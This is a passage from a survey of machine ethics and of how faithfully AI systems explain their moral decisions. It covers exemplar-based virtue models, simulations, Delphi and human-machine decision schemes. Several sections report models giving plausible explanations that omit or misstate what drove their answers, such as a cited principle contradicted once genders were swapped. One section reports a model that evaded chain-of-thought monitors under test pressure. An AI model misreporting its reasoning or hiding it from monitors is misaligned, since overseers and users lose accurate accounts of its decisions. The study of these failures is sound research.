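According to Govindarajulu and colleagues, the philosopher Linda Zagzebski builds a theory of virtue around exemplars. She starts from a view about how words get their meaning. People can use the word "water" correctly without knowing any chemistry, as long as they know which stuff it refers to. Similarly, they understand "honesty" by reference to honest people. They identify these exemplars through the emotion of admiration, then study them to learn what traits they have.

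Govindarajulu and colleagues translate this into a formal logic:

1. A learner admires another agent's action if the action pleases it and it believes the action has positive total utility. The total is the value of the states that the action brings about, minus the value of those it ends, up to some time limit.
2. An agent becomes an exemplar for the learner after triggering its admiration a set number of times.
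3. A trait is a pair ⟨σ, α⟩, where σ is a type of situation and α a type of action. An agent has the trait if it has done α in enough situations that fit the general pattern σ.
4. If the learner believes that an exemplar has the trait ⟨σ, α⟩, it adopts the trait, and from then on it does α whenever σ holds.

The program finds the general pattern by replacing whatever differs between the examples with a variable. If the exemplar is truthful when talking to Jack and to Jill, the program infers that the exemplar is truthful when talking to anyone. A trait counts as a virtue if enough virtuous agents have it, and an agent counts as virtuous if enough others regard it as an exemplar.

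In a small simulation, a seller has one new item and one old one and describes both accurately. An observer that regards the seller as an exemplar learns a trait from these descriptions. When someone asks the observer about a third item, which is old, the observer answers that it is old.

This program could explain unusually fully why it said that the item was old. It believed that the item was old, and it had learned to report such beliefs from two statements by a particular seller. This is close to the explanation we would expect from the premise about exemplars. But the researchers entered as an assumption that the seller was an exemplar, so in this run the observer could not truthfully report that it had come to admire the seller.

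The trait the observer learned is also narrower than what people usually mean by "honesty", because it applies only if the observer believes that making the statement has positive utility. If the observer believed that admitting an item's age had negative utility, the trait would not lead it to admit the age, yet that is when a buyer most needs an honest seller. Someone who heard "it told you because it is honest" would expect it to be honest in those cases too.

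Stenseke objects that consequences drive this model more than virtue does, because admiration depends on utility. The objection also applies to the model's explanations. If a buyer asks why the observer learned from this seller rather than another, the full answer ultimately rests on a set of utilities, and Govindarajulu and colleagues leave open where these come from.

Exemplars share a weakness with precedent cases: an observer can learn different lessons from the same example. The seller's two accurate descriptions are evidence of honesty, but they also fit a habit of being accurate when somebody is watching. The stored rule shows which of these the observer learned, while naming the seller doesn't, and people could read the rule without hearing about the seller.

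People may also disagree about who is exemplary. *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons* (Stenseke, 2022) raises this problem for exemplar-based proposals in general, including Mabaso's. Berberich and Diepold suggest that each culture could choose its exemplars democratically. They consider using Plutarch's biographies and religious texts, but decide that these contain too little material and describe situations too unlike modern ones. They would prefer to record how large numbers of people behave in a standard set of situations. Inverse reinforcement learning would then estimate which goals best explain that behaviour, and the machine would train itself to pursue them. This method gives up the concrete exemplar, because the machine would learn from many people and nobody could point to one whose example it followed.

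### Courage as a number

Stenseke tested his own approach in BridgeWorld, a simulated group of islands. A hundred agents live on the central island, which has no food, and cross bridges each day to look for it on the four surrounding islands. Agents have a 10 per cent chance of falling into the water on each outward crossing. An agent that falls in drowns unless another agent on the same bridge rescues it, and a failed rescue kills both. Agents can also beg for food and ask each other where to find it.

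Each agent has three virtues, courage, generosity and honesty, and each virtue is a number between −1 and +1. The scale follows Aristotle's idea that a virtue is a balance between extremes, so −1 on courage is cowardice and +1 is recklessness. When an agent falls into the water, the simulation picks a number in the same range for the strength of the current. Another agent attempts a rescue if its courage is higher than that number.

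Suppose an agent with a courage of 0.4 attempts a rescue in a current of 0.35. Reporting both numbers would be a completely faithful explanation, and people could use it to predict what the agent would do in any other current. Under Stenseke's rules, a rescue in a current of 0.4 succeeds about 30 per cent of the time, so this agent will attempt any rescue with a better chance than that. This explanation is much more informative than "it is courageous", and some people who heard it might call the agent reckless.

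The prediction may not hold for long, because the agents learn. After each response to a request, an agent checks whether the result served its aim and adjusts the relevant virtue by 0.1. An agent that cares only about itself counts every rescue as a loss, so its courage would drop from 0.4 to 0.3, and the next day it would ignore a call for help in the same current. Until the learning settles, the agent doesn't meet Alfano's condition that a virtue should be stable.

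Courage in BridgeWorld also applies only to rescues. Stenseke linked each type of request to a single virtue, so virtues could not conflict, and he acknowledges that real applications would have to deal with such conflicts. The agents would have behaved the same if he had called the number for courage "risk tolerance". Readers who expect a courageous agent to stand up to a bully or admit a mistake are relying on what they know about courageous people.

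The simulation has exemplars too. Agents meet at random, and one copies another's virtues if they share an aim and the other has been more successful at it. Stenseke compared death rates after 1,000 days, averaged over ten runs. He scaled the rates to fit his graphs, so they are meaningful only relative to each other.

| What the agents learned from | Death rate without exemplars | Death rate with exemplars |
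|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no learning) | 2.45 | not tested |
| Their own interests | 3.04 | 4.08 |
| Praise and blame from others | 2.22 | 2.29 |
| A mixture of selfish and selfless aims | 1.84 | 1.80 |

Copying exemplars made little difference to the agents with mixed aims or to those that responded to praise. It raised the death rate among the selfish agents by about a third, because their exemplars were the agents that had been most successful at being selfish. An agent in any group could faithfully explain its behavior by saying "I copied someone who was doing better than I was", but in the selfish group that explanation would give nobody a reason to approve.

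Stenseke defines virtues by the aim they serve, partly to avoid the circular idea that virtues are whatever traits virtuous people have. He calls this aim eudaimonia, Aristotle's word for flourishing. This definition removes the circularity and also allows a further explanation, that the agent became courageous because courage served its aim. But how good this is as a moral explanation depends on the aim. An agent trained on praise tells the truth because others have praised it for doing so, and it might learn to lie among agents that praised lying. Children also learn honesty partly through praise, although their parents usually hope they will come to understand why honesty matters.

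### Traits inside a neural network

People can explain a BridgeWorld agent because each of its virtues is a number they can read. In Stenseke's more ambitious design, each virtue is a neural network. One network classifies the situation and passes it to the appropriate virtue, which chooses an action. Another network classifies the result, and a reward system strengthens or weakens the virtue accordingly.

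A record of this route would be a faithful but partial explanation. Suppose a care system built this way bluntly repeats the risks to a frightened patient who has refused treatment. The record might show that the system wrongly sent the case to its honesty network instead of its compassion network, and a developer would know to retrain the classifier. But if the compassion network had handled the case and the system had still been blunt, the record would not show why. Stenseke accepts that a system like this could behave immorally without anyone being able to understand the cause.

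The agents that Vishwanath and colleagues propose would raise the same difficulty. They want to train these agents in role-playing games such as *Papers, Please*, in which the player is an immigration officer who must process documents correctly to earn enough to feed a family. The officer can break the rules to help someone in trouble or to collect a bribe. An agent that lets in a traveller without papers may therefore look compassionate even if it acted for a bribe. To find out whether it is compassionate, people would have to present it with similar travellers with and without bribes, or find a way to interpret the network. Vishwanath and colleagues recommend explainable AI for this reason.

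Bench-Capon therefore disagrees with Berberich and Diepold less than it seems, because they have different machines in mind. His agent has a ranking of values that people can read, while theirs would have dispositions spread across a network. The systems that can faithfully report their traits all store them in a form their designers fixed in advance, whether as a ranking, a logical rule or a named number. MedEthEx's clauses are readable for the same reason, though it has nothing to do with virtue. Many supporters of virtue like the idea that machines could pick up moral subtleties that nobody knows how to write down. To the extent that a machine does this, people probably won't be able to read its traits either.

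### Whether people see character in machines

Trait explanations are useful only if people are willing to think of machines as having a character. Stenseke cites a 2020 experiment in which Gamez and colleagues found that people attributed moral qualities less strongly to AI systems than to humans, but were still willing to see the systems as having a moral character. Gamez and colleagues were studying whether virtuous machines could belong to the moral community, not how to explain machine decisions. Their result still gives some support to the first premise, because it suggests that many people would find it natural to say of a machine, "it told you because it is honest."

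It doesn't show that the sentence would help them. Someone who hears that a care robot is kind may assume it has everything that usually goes with kindness in a person, such as noticing when a patient is close to tears. They would assume this because the word is familiar, which is supposed to be its advantage. If the designers meant only that the robot ranks patients' comfort above its cleaning schedule, a nurse might leave it alone with patients it can't look after.

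Researchers could test this by adapting the experiment in which Krarup and colleagues asked people to predict a robot's verdict on a new case. One group would learn that the robot is altruistic and another would see its ranking of needs, and both would predict its next choice. The robot's ranking and ordinary altruism should lead to different actions in the new case, since otherwise people could get the right answer just by imagining a kind person. It would be worth making the same comparison for a language model trained towards a written description of good character.

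## Explanations written by language models

A language model can explain the same moral decision in several ways. Suppose a nurse asks it about the woman who refuses a blood thinner because her daughter is pressing her to refuse, and it recommends trying again. It can justify this by citing the duty to prevent harm, comparing her with a patient whose relatives pushed him into an operation, or describing what a compassionate nurse would do. All three may be good justifications, but the model will write whichever one the nurse asks for, so the text alone is weak evidence that the duty, the precedent or the virtue influenced the recommendation.

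HERA's designers can extract reasons from the formula that produced a verdict. Nobody can yet reliably extract reasons from a language model's computation, so researchers mostly test the model's explanations by studying its inputs and outputs.

### Delphi: moral verdicts from a crowd

Delphi, an early system of this kind, gave verdicts with almost no explanation. The Allen Institute for AI released it in October 2021 alongside the paper *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021). People typed in an action and got back a short judgment such as "it's rude".

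In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) describe building Delphi by taking a language model already trained on common-sense questions and training it further on 1.7 million moral judgments about everyday situations. Most of the judgments came from educated white Americans doing paid online tasks. The design follows Rawls's 1951 proposal to look for patterns in many people's judgments about particular cases, and the researchers gave Delphi no principles to apply.

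Delphi's judgments could change with context. It labelled killing a bear wrong, killing one to save a child okay, and killing one to please a child wrong. On situations held back from its training, it matched the crowd's judgments 92.8 per cent of the time. GPT-4 matched them 79.5 per cent of the time, although Delphi had been trained on other judgments from the same collection.

Small changes to the input could also produce strange results. According to the Carnegie Council, Delphi rated spending $15,000 or $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children as okay, but spending $15 billion as wasteful. Nautilus reported that Delphi rated becoming a robot "bad" but becoming a cyborg "acceptable".

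Jiang and colleagues measured the effect of wording more systematically. They combined 38 human rights with 213 descriptions of people to make about 8,000 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3 per cent of them. When they changed "have" to "should have", Delphi rejected only 0.2 per cent. Part of this difference is reasonable, since the original wording can also be read as a claim about how the world is. But a user who saw only a verdict could not tell which reading Delphi had responded to.

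The researchers have since published two successors to Delphi. They trained Delphi+ on corrected answers to queries from the public website, which reduced the two error rates to 0.7 and 0.1 per cent. Delphi-Hybrid is more relevant to explanation. It rephrases a situation, splits it into parts and has Delphi judge each version. It then adds verdicts from ten moral rules, such as "do not kill", marks conflicting judgments, and looks for the overall verdict that best fits the other judgments. It gave a negative verdict on "mass genocide for greater good".

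The resulting graph shows people which judgments the program combined and which it discarded. It faithfully explains this last step, but the judgments from Delphi remain opaque. Jiang and colleagues say that Delphi is not ready to guide anyone's everyday moral decisions.

### Explaining before or after the answer

Today's chat models write full explanations. A model produces text piece by piece, predicting each piece from all the text so far, including its own. Unlike Baum and colleagues' robot, which stores its arguments, it keeps no list of reasons, although its earlier calculations can still influence what it writes later.

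If a model gives its verdict before its explanation, the explanation can't have caused the verdict. The explanation may still be accurate, just as a nurse may correctly remember why she did something. But the model has learned from an enormous number of human moral arguments, so it can probably write a plausible argument for whichever verdict it has given.

Reasoning that a model writes before its verdict can affect that verdict, because it becomes part of the text from which the model calculates it. Researchers call such reasoning a chain of thought. Many recent models write a long chain of thought before they answer, then give the user a shorter explanation, which may not match it.

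Reasoning written before an answer can still have little influence on it. In *Breaking the Chain* (2026), researchers had models write an intermediate structure before answering, then edited that structure. The models' answers were often consistent with the original structures, but often stayed the same after the edits. Suppose a model writes that the woman's refusal is not autonomous and recommends trying again. If a tester changes the line to say that her refusal is fully autonomous, and the model still recommends trying again, the recommendation probably didn't depend on that line.

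### Changing one fact

Changing the facts and asking again also works for language models, because it needs no access to their internals. If a model accepts the woman's refusal when the daughter's pressure is removed from the case, a faithful explanation of its original recommendation should have mentioned that pressure. A model can give different answers to the same question, so the tester should run each version several times.

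An unchanged verdict is much harder to interpret than a changed one. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses a test in which researchers insert random adjectives into a question. If the answer changes, the new explanation should contain the inserted word. If the answer stays the same, the test doesn't show whether the explanation is faithful. When removing a reason the model cited leaves the verdict unchanged, the result can be inconclusive too, because another reason may have been enough by itself.

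A tester can also ask the model to predict its own behaviour. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) has models propose an edit that would reverse their answer, then checks whether the edit does reverse it. For example, a model might claim that it would accept the refusal if the daughter were not involved, and a nurse could check this in a minute by removing her from the case and asking again.

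In another experiment, published in 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured option A. When the hint changed the answer, the chain of thought mentioned it about 25 per cent of the time for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 39 per cent for DeepSeek R1. These were not moral questions, and both models are now old, but the result shows that a model can write long, plausible reasoning that omits what changed its answer.

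### Using an explanation to predict the next verdict

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue that hint experiments become less useful as models improve, because the hints influence newer models less often. They propose that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. This standard also addresses a weakness of checking whether an explanation mentions a factor. A model could pass that check by listing every fact in the case, but a long list wouldn't help anyone predict its next decision.

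In their experiment, another language model sees a question, the tested model's answer and a slightly different question. It predicts the answer to the new question, once with the tested model's explanation and once without it. If its accuracy is *A*₀ without the explanation and *A*₁ with it, the score is

(*A*₁ − *A*₀) / (1 − *A*₀).

For example, if the explanation raises accuracy from 80 to 86 per cent, it removes 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, so the score is 30 per cent.

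Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets, using five other models to make the predictions. Every model's explanations helped, with average scores ranging from 11 to 37 per cent. But averages differed greatly by subject: 42.8 per cent for questions about diabetes and only 6.0 per cent, the lowest of all, for dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save. The experiment gives some reason to trust models' explanations in general, but very little reason to trust them for moral decisions of this kind.

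In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that the numbers were equal and that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, although the principle it had cited would have required it to continue. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similarly misleading explanation for the same dilemma.

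Both of GPT-5.2's choices spared the women, which suggests that gender influenced the decision. But Mayne and colleagues recorded only one answer to each version, so some such reversals may be due to chance. When they ran the questions repeatedly on two smaller models, random variation explained less than half of the shortfall from a perfect score. The obvious next step for this dilemma would be to run both versions a hundred times.

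Depending on the model, between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. The rate was 7.7 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 6.4 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5. Such an explanation may be worse than none, because someone who believes it will be confident in a wrong prediction.

Mayne and colleagues also replaced each model's explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations were more useful. For the GPT-5 family, they removed 35.9 per cent of errors, compared with 31.7 per cent for the substitutes. For Google's Gemma 3 family, the figures were 35.0 and 33.2 per cent. The researchers take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves.

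The advantage is consistent but small. Another model given only the question and the answer could provide roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. Most of these explanations' usefulness could therefore have come from a good guess about why a model would give that answer, without any report of what happened inside it. Such a guess may be enough for a nurse who only wants to know what the system will recommend next, but a developer trying to repair the system needs the actual cause.

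### The reasons models give

Models can also agree with people about what is right while citing different reasons. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) gave 500 short moral questions to people and to several models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority human verdict 88 to 89 per cent of the time.

For some questions, anyone who judged an action wrong also had to choose at least one principle, such as avoiding harm or keeping promises, from a list of ten based on Ross's duties. Machidon and colleagues measured the overlap between two respondents by dividing the number of principles both chose by the number at least one chose. If a nurse picks harm and honesty and a model picks harm and respect, the overlap is one-third.

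The average overlap on these questions was 0.35 between a person and a model and 0.42 between two people, so people disagreed with each other almost as much as they disagreed with models. Machidon and colleagues emphasise the difference between people and models, and they found that models also chose the principles in different proportions from people. The leading models agreed much more closely with each other, with an overlap of 0.69, so someone who asks three models for their reasons may mistake their similarity for independent confirmation. The researchers point out that these results don't show which principles caused the verdicts.

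In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) compared the reasons models gave with the choices they made. They collected more than 600 responses from 13 models to six well-known dilemmas. Other language models scored the responses on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's scale of moral development, which rises from avoiding punishment to applying universal principles. The top two stages accounted for 86 per cent of the responses, compared with roughly 20 per cent for human adults.

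For most models, the reasons and choices broadly matched. A few, including Llama 4 Scout, often gave high-minded reasons for choices that better fitted a lower stage of moral reasoning. Kasat and colleagues suggest that training teaches models the language of mature moral reasoning because people reward it.

That may be true, but the measure of inconsistency is questionable. Kohlberg scored the reasons people gave rather than what they chose, and someone might steal a drug for a dying wife out of principle or out of fear of her family. Assigning a stage to the choice alone requires a further judgment, which a language model made in this study. The study also can't show whether the consistent explanations were faithful. For example, GPT-5.2 justified its choice by referring to not taking active measures, and this explanation fitted the choice until the researchers swapped the men and the women.

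### Reading a model's reasoning to monitor it

AI companies have a practical reason to want faithful reasoning, because they use automated monitors to check it for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on September 3 for the release of GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include anything incriminating. It sometimes evaded the monitors when testers pushed it to do so.

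OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which people told the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text, and its other tests suggest that Astra is less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions. The tests didn't examine whether Astra explains moral decisions faithfully. But they show that the reasoning of a newer, more capable model can reveal less, so the results for GPT-5.2 may not hold for Astra. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their chains of thought.

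Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass their calculations through the same layers repeatedly. This lets the model do more of its work without writing anything down. Some outside experts mainly feared that other companies would take the technique further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning steps.

Researchers can also try to bypass the written explanation. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) examines models' internal states during moral tasks using probes, which are simple programs trained to detect a particular kind of information. A probe might detect information about the daughter's pressure in a model's internal states even though the model's explanation left it out. But information can be present without affecting the verdict, so a tester would still have to change that information and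 see whether the verdict changed.

### What high ratings measure

People often like the moral explanations that language models write. In a version of the Turing test for moral reasoning, published in 2024, Eyal Aharoni and colleagues showed 299 American adults pairs of moral evaluations, one written by a person and one by GPT-4, without revealing the sources. The participants rated GPT-4's evaluations higher on almost every measure, including virtue, intelligence and trustworthiness. The researchers then told them that a computer had written one of each pair, and participants identified which one more often than chance would predict, possibly because GPT-4's evaluations seemed better written.

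In 2025, Danica Dillion and colleagues made a harder comparison, between GPT-4o and *The Ethicist*, a *New York Times* advice column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. Kasat and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Garcia and colleagues in which participants also preferred models' moral judgments and were only modestly better than chance at recognising them.

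These results are good evidence that people find the models' arguments convincing, which may affect how readily they follow the advice. The results can't show that the arguments are faithful, because the raters saw only the text. Suppose two models give the nurse the same recommendation and the same paragraph about the woman's autonomy, but only one would change its recommendation if the daughter's pressure stopped. Raters would have to give both paragraphs the same score.

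Researchers who study explanation use "plausibility" for the quality that raters can judge. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) repeats a point from earlier work by Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful, or faithful without being plausible. Faithfulness is a matter of degree, so an explanation can get partial credit for the predictions it gets right. Raters would probably have given a good score to GPT-5.2's explanation of why the car should continue, since a reluctance to intervene is a respectable moral position. The explanation "I chose to spare the women" might have scored worse but been closer to the truth.

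High ratings could make inaccurate explanations more common if developers train models on people's preferences. If people prefer well-argued explanations whether or not they are accurate, training will reward good arguments more directly than accuracy. A well-argued answer may still be what a person needs when they want help thinking through their own dilemma, but it can mislead them if they treat it as a record of how the system decided.

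### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

Anthropic tries to give its models good character partly by explaining its reasons to them. On January 21, 2026, it published *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long document about the values and behaviour it wants from Claude. According to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026), the company uses the document to create training examples and to rank possible responses during training.

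Askell and colleagues include some absolute prohibitions in the document, but they generally prefer good values and judgment to strict rules. They argue that rules can't anticipate every situation and may teach the wrong lesson. A model trained to always recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this doesn't help the person, might learn that it is the kind of system that protects itself first. They admit that relying on judgment comes "at some expense of predictability, transparency, and evaluability". Berberich and Diepold identified much the same drawback in virtue-based machines.

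Anthropic expects that explaining its intentions to Claude will make training more likely to produce good values. This claim is about Claude's behavior, and it could be true even if Claude explained its decisions badly. Similarly, a child whose parents gave her excellent reasons to be honest may grow up honest but still be poor at explaining why she did a particular thing.

Suppose a user shows Claude a poem, and Claude criticises it and says that honesty required this. Anthropic's constitution for Claude rules out even white lies, on the grounds that people need to be able to trust what AI systems tell them. That explains why Anthropic wanted an honest model, but it doesn't establish that honesty produced this reply. Claude might have learned from its training examples to find fault with any poem. A tester could check by showing Claude an excellent poem. If Claude invented faults in that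 one too, honesty would be a justification taken from the constitution and not the cause of the criticism.

The constitution addresses faithfulness. Claude may explore ideas freely while reasoning, but its visible reasoning should "reflect the true, underlying reasoning that drives its final behavior". This is the right standard, but it is only evidence of what the company wants, and Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may not always live up to the document.

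Claude Opus 4.5 was trained this way. In *Claude's new constitution*, Willison (2026) recounts how a user got the model to reproduce a long description of its values in late 2025, and how Amanda Askell confirmed that the description had been part of its training. The model still gave a misleading explanation like GPT-5.2's in the dilemma about the four men and four women, so training on stated values evidently did not prevent such explanations. It is unknown whether the training made them rarer, because Mayne and colleagues had no version of Claude trained without the description to compare.

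## Ways of dividing a moral decision between people and machines

A hospital could involve its nurses in a care system's moral decisions in several ways. It could ask them in advance to judge hundreds of cases in which patients refuse treatment, and train the system on their answers. It could let the system handle routine refusals and call a nurse only when a patient's wishes and health conflict. Or it could give nurses a program that helps them examine opinions they already hold.

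In these hybrid human-machine systems, a person may supply judgments for training, settle a conflict that the machine has found, or revise her own view with the machine's help. The explanation she needs depends more on her role than on how much control she keeps, which is what Parasuraman's ten-level scale measures. For example, a nurse who judges training cases needs to know how the hospital will use her answers, while one who settles a conflict needs to understand her options.

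### Labels from the public

In 2023, Chen, Wang and Qu proposed building ethical AI around annotation, the work of attaching labels such as "acceptable" or "wrong" to the examples from which a system learns. They think that human labels are transparent but slow and expensive to produce, while automatic labels are cheap but unreliable. They therefore want people to label a small sample and a program to extend the labels to the rest. Their proposal has four modules:

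1. Scenario identification: researchers choose an ethical scenario and publish an online questionnaire about it, seeking answers from different countries and ethnic groups.
2. Data annotation: people label some of the answers, and a program that learns from labelled and unlabelled examples together labels others.
3. Reinforcement learning: rewards and penalties improve the program that does the labelling.
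4. Active learning: the program picks more examples to learn from, mixing ones it is uncertain about, ones unlike those it has seen, and random ones. The second and third modules then run again.

Active learning makes good use of people's time by asking them about the cases where the program's predictions are least certain. Suppose the program makes high-confidence predictions about patients who refuse on religious grounds but gives even odds on the woman whose daughter is pressing her to refuse a blood thinner. A nurse's answer about the woman will improve the program more than an answer about another religious refusal.

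It is less clear whose morality the labels would record. Chen, Wang and Qu criticise Delphi for relying on a narrow group of American annotators, and they want a much broader sample. But they also argue that no ethical system applies everywhere, so each system can serve only a particular community, such as a Catholic district or a professional body, and should follow that community's rules. These aims conflict, because a worldwide questionnaire would add little if a Catholic hospital's code determines which answers are right.

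Their design resolves the conflict in favour of the code, because annotators have to redo any label that fails the ethical criteria. A nurse whose label failed because she disagreed with the criteria would have to redo it. The finished system would then reflect the moral views of whoever wrote the criteria, while appearing to rest on the judgment of many nurses.

Chen, Wang and Qu also want the rounds to continue until people no longer disagree with the system or with each other. Reasonable nurses may never agree about the woman and her daughter. The process would then either never end or wear down the minority, and nobody who saw the final labels would know that anyone had disagreed.

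Chen, Wang and Qu did not build a system of this kind. Their evidence comes from tasks such as diagnosing pancreatic cancer and classifying images, where one program cut its error rate from 38 to 11 per cent with only 250 labelled examples. Researchers can check those answers independently, since a patient either has a tumour or doesn't. For moral questions, "accuracy" means agreement with the labels, so a high score doesn't mean the labels are right. The proposal mainly covers what its designers think they can quantify, such as prohibitions on injury and fraud. It excludes fairness and happiness, and so leaves out much of what makes moral decisions hard.

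### Models that vote on their makers' behalf

WeBuildAI, which Min Kyung Lee and colleagues described in 2019, keeps disagreement visible. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers collect surplus food and deliver it to organisations that feed people. Somebody has to choose which organisation receives each donation, and the nearest one may not have the greatest need.

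Lee and colleagues asked a charity's donors, volunteers, staff and recipient organisations to help design a program that recommends who should receive donations. Participants chose between pairs of imaginary recipients that differed in features such as travel time and local poverty. A learning program used these choices to build a model of how much each feature mattered to each participant. Participants could also write their own scoring rules, then pick whichever of the two models represented them better.

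When a donation arrives, each participant's model ranks the organisations that could receive it. The program combines the rankings with a Borda count, in which a higher place earns more points. Suppose three models rank organisations A, B and C, with 2 points for first place, 1 for second and 0 for third. A volunteer's model ranks them A, B, C because A is nearest. A recipient's model ranks them B, C, A, and a staff member's ranks them C, B, A. B wins with 4 points, against 3 for C and 2 for A, although only one model put it first.

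The votes also serve as the explanation. A staff member sees the recommended organisations and how each group's model ranked them, then makes the final choice. The explanation is faithful because the votes produced the recommendation. It also offers a kind of justification, since a volunteer who preferred A can see that the program counted her view and that others outvoted her. But the votes don't show why the recipient's model ranked B first. To learn that, someone would have to look at the model's weights. The votes also can't reflect a fact that none of the models includes, such as a broken refrigerator at B. The staff member may know about the refrigerator, which is a good reason to leave the final choice to a person.

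The evidence for WeBuildAI is much better than the evidence for Chen, Wang and Qu's proposal, because real stakeholders built the models. These stakeholders felt confident that the models represented their beliefs, and they learned how inconsistent the charity's decisions had been. When Lee and colleagues ran the program on past donations, it distributed food more equitably than the staff had. However, the participants had put hours into the program, so their approval is weak evidence that other donors and volunteers would accept it. Someone also has to decide how many votes each group gets, and putting that to a vote would require first deciding who can take part.

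### Arguments that train a machine

WeBuildAI's participants express their views before any particular donation arrives. A system can instead look for conflicts while running and ask a person to settle them. One such system began as *AJAR*, a method of training machines with arguments, by Alcaraz, Boissier and colleagues (2023). Co-author Rémy Chaput explains the method in the chapter *Designing a reward function through symbolic judgments*.

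The setting is a simulated neighbourhood whose buildings share a small electricity network. The smaller version has 20 households, five offices and a school. Each building has a learning agent that decides how much energy to use, store, give to the neighbours or trade with the national grid. Four programs called judges assess each agent's actions, one for whether the building has the energy it needs, one for cost, one for whether comfort is shared fairly between buildings, and one for environmental sustainability.

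Each judge has a graph of arguments for and against the claim that an agent's action respected its value. The graph also records which arguments attack which others. After every action, the program works out a reward:

1. It removes the arguments that are false in the current situation, along with their attacks.
2. It keeps the arguments that nothing attacks, removes whatever they attack, and repeats this until nothing changes. The arguments it keeps are called the grounded extension.
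3. It counts the remaining arguments for the action (*P*) and against it (*C*). The simplest score is *P* / (*P* + *C*), or 0.5 if there are none of either.
4. It combines the four judges' scores into a single reward, for example by averaging them or taking the lowest.

Suppose an agent uses a lot of electricity. The argument "It did not consume too much" counts in its favour. A second argument, "It consumed more than the average", counts against it and attacks the first. A third, "It had been short of energy for some time", attacks the second and so defends the first. If the agent had been short of energy, only the argument in its favour is left to count, and the score is 1. If not, the program removes the third argument, the second defeats the first, and the score is 0.

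Unlike Bench-Capon's agents, AJAR's judges have no ranking of values. Each value has its own graph, so an argument about cost cannot attack one about the environment, and designers can add or remove a value without redrawing the other graphs. In some runs, the researchers started with only the cost judge and added the others one at a time, after 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 steps.

The arguments can help developers see why an agent has learned something undesirable. In an imagined example, an agent learns to hoard energy at one step and collect a high reward for giving it away at the next. The rewards alone would alternate between low and high for no obvious reason, but the list of arguments would show "stored too much" followed by "gave a lot". A developer could then add an argument about hoarding that attacks the argument about generosity.

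But these arguments explain the reward, not the agent's choice. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes the judges as supervising the agent during its learning phase. When the agent later chooses, it looks up which action has the highest learned value and doesn't consult any arguments. "It gave energy to its neighbours because that is generous" may be a good account of how the agent came to behave this way, but a faithful explanation of a particular choice would cite the learned values. Chaput describes the arguments as material for explanations and does not call the method an explanation technique.

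The agents reached an average reward above 0.9 out of 1 with every scoring method and in every scenario. The judges give these rewards, so the result shows that the agents learned to satisfy the judges, but not that residents would approve of the agents' behaviour. Chaput expects people without technical training to find graphs easier to read than logical rules, but did not test this.

### A machine that asks its user

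Combining the scores hides conflicts between values. *Identifying and addressing dilemmas with contextualized user preferences*, another of Chaput's chapters, points out that scores of 0.5 and 0.5 have the same average as 1 and 0, so an agent that moderately respects both cost and the environment would get the same reward as one that respects cost perfectly and ignores the environment. Taking the lowest score has a similar problem, since it treats 0.2 and 0.2 the same as 0.2 and 0.8.

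In *Learning to identify and settle dilemmas through contextual user preferences*, Chaput, Matignon and Guillermin keep the scores for the four values separate and have the system ask the user about conflicts between them. During training, each agent estimates how well each action serves each value. To discover actions suited to different priorities, it explores with five sets of weights, one that treats the values equally and four that each put 90 per cent of the weight on a single value.

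The estimates are hard to interpret by themselves because they grow with the length of training. The program therefore divides each one by the estimate the action would have if it had always earned the maximum reward. Let *Q*ₖ be the estimate for value *k*, *M*ₖ the maximum version, and *t*ₖ a threshold that the user sets. An action is acceptable if

*Q*ₖ / *M*ₖ ≥ *t*ₖ for every value *k*.

A situation is a dilemma if no available action is acceptable. Users can enter alternative requirements, such as at least 60 per cent on both ecology and well-being, or 80 per cent on ecology and only 50 on well-being.

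Once the agent is in use, it proceeds as follows:

1. If at least one action is acceptable, it acts without asking.
2. If none is, it checks whether the situation falls within a context that the user has already defined. A context is a range for each thing the agent observes. Chaput (2023), in *Machine Ethics and Normative Systems*, gives the example of a time between 6 and 9 o'clock with between 2,000 and 5,000 units of energy available.
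3. If it finds such a context, it repeats the action that the user chose there.
4. Otherwise it shows the user a short list of actions. The user picks one and sets the limits of a new context.

Suppose a user requires at least 60 per cent on both comfort and the environment. The agent knows three actions. The first scores 80 on comfort and 40 on the environment, the second 50 and 90, and the third 55 and 58. None meets both requirements, so the agent asks the user. If the user had required only 50 per cent on comfort, the second action would have been acceptable, and the agent would have decided without telling the user.

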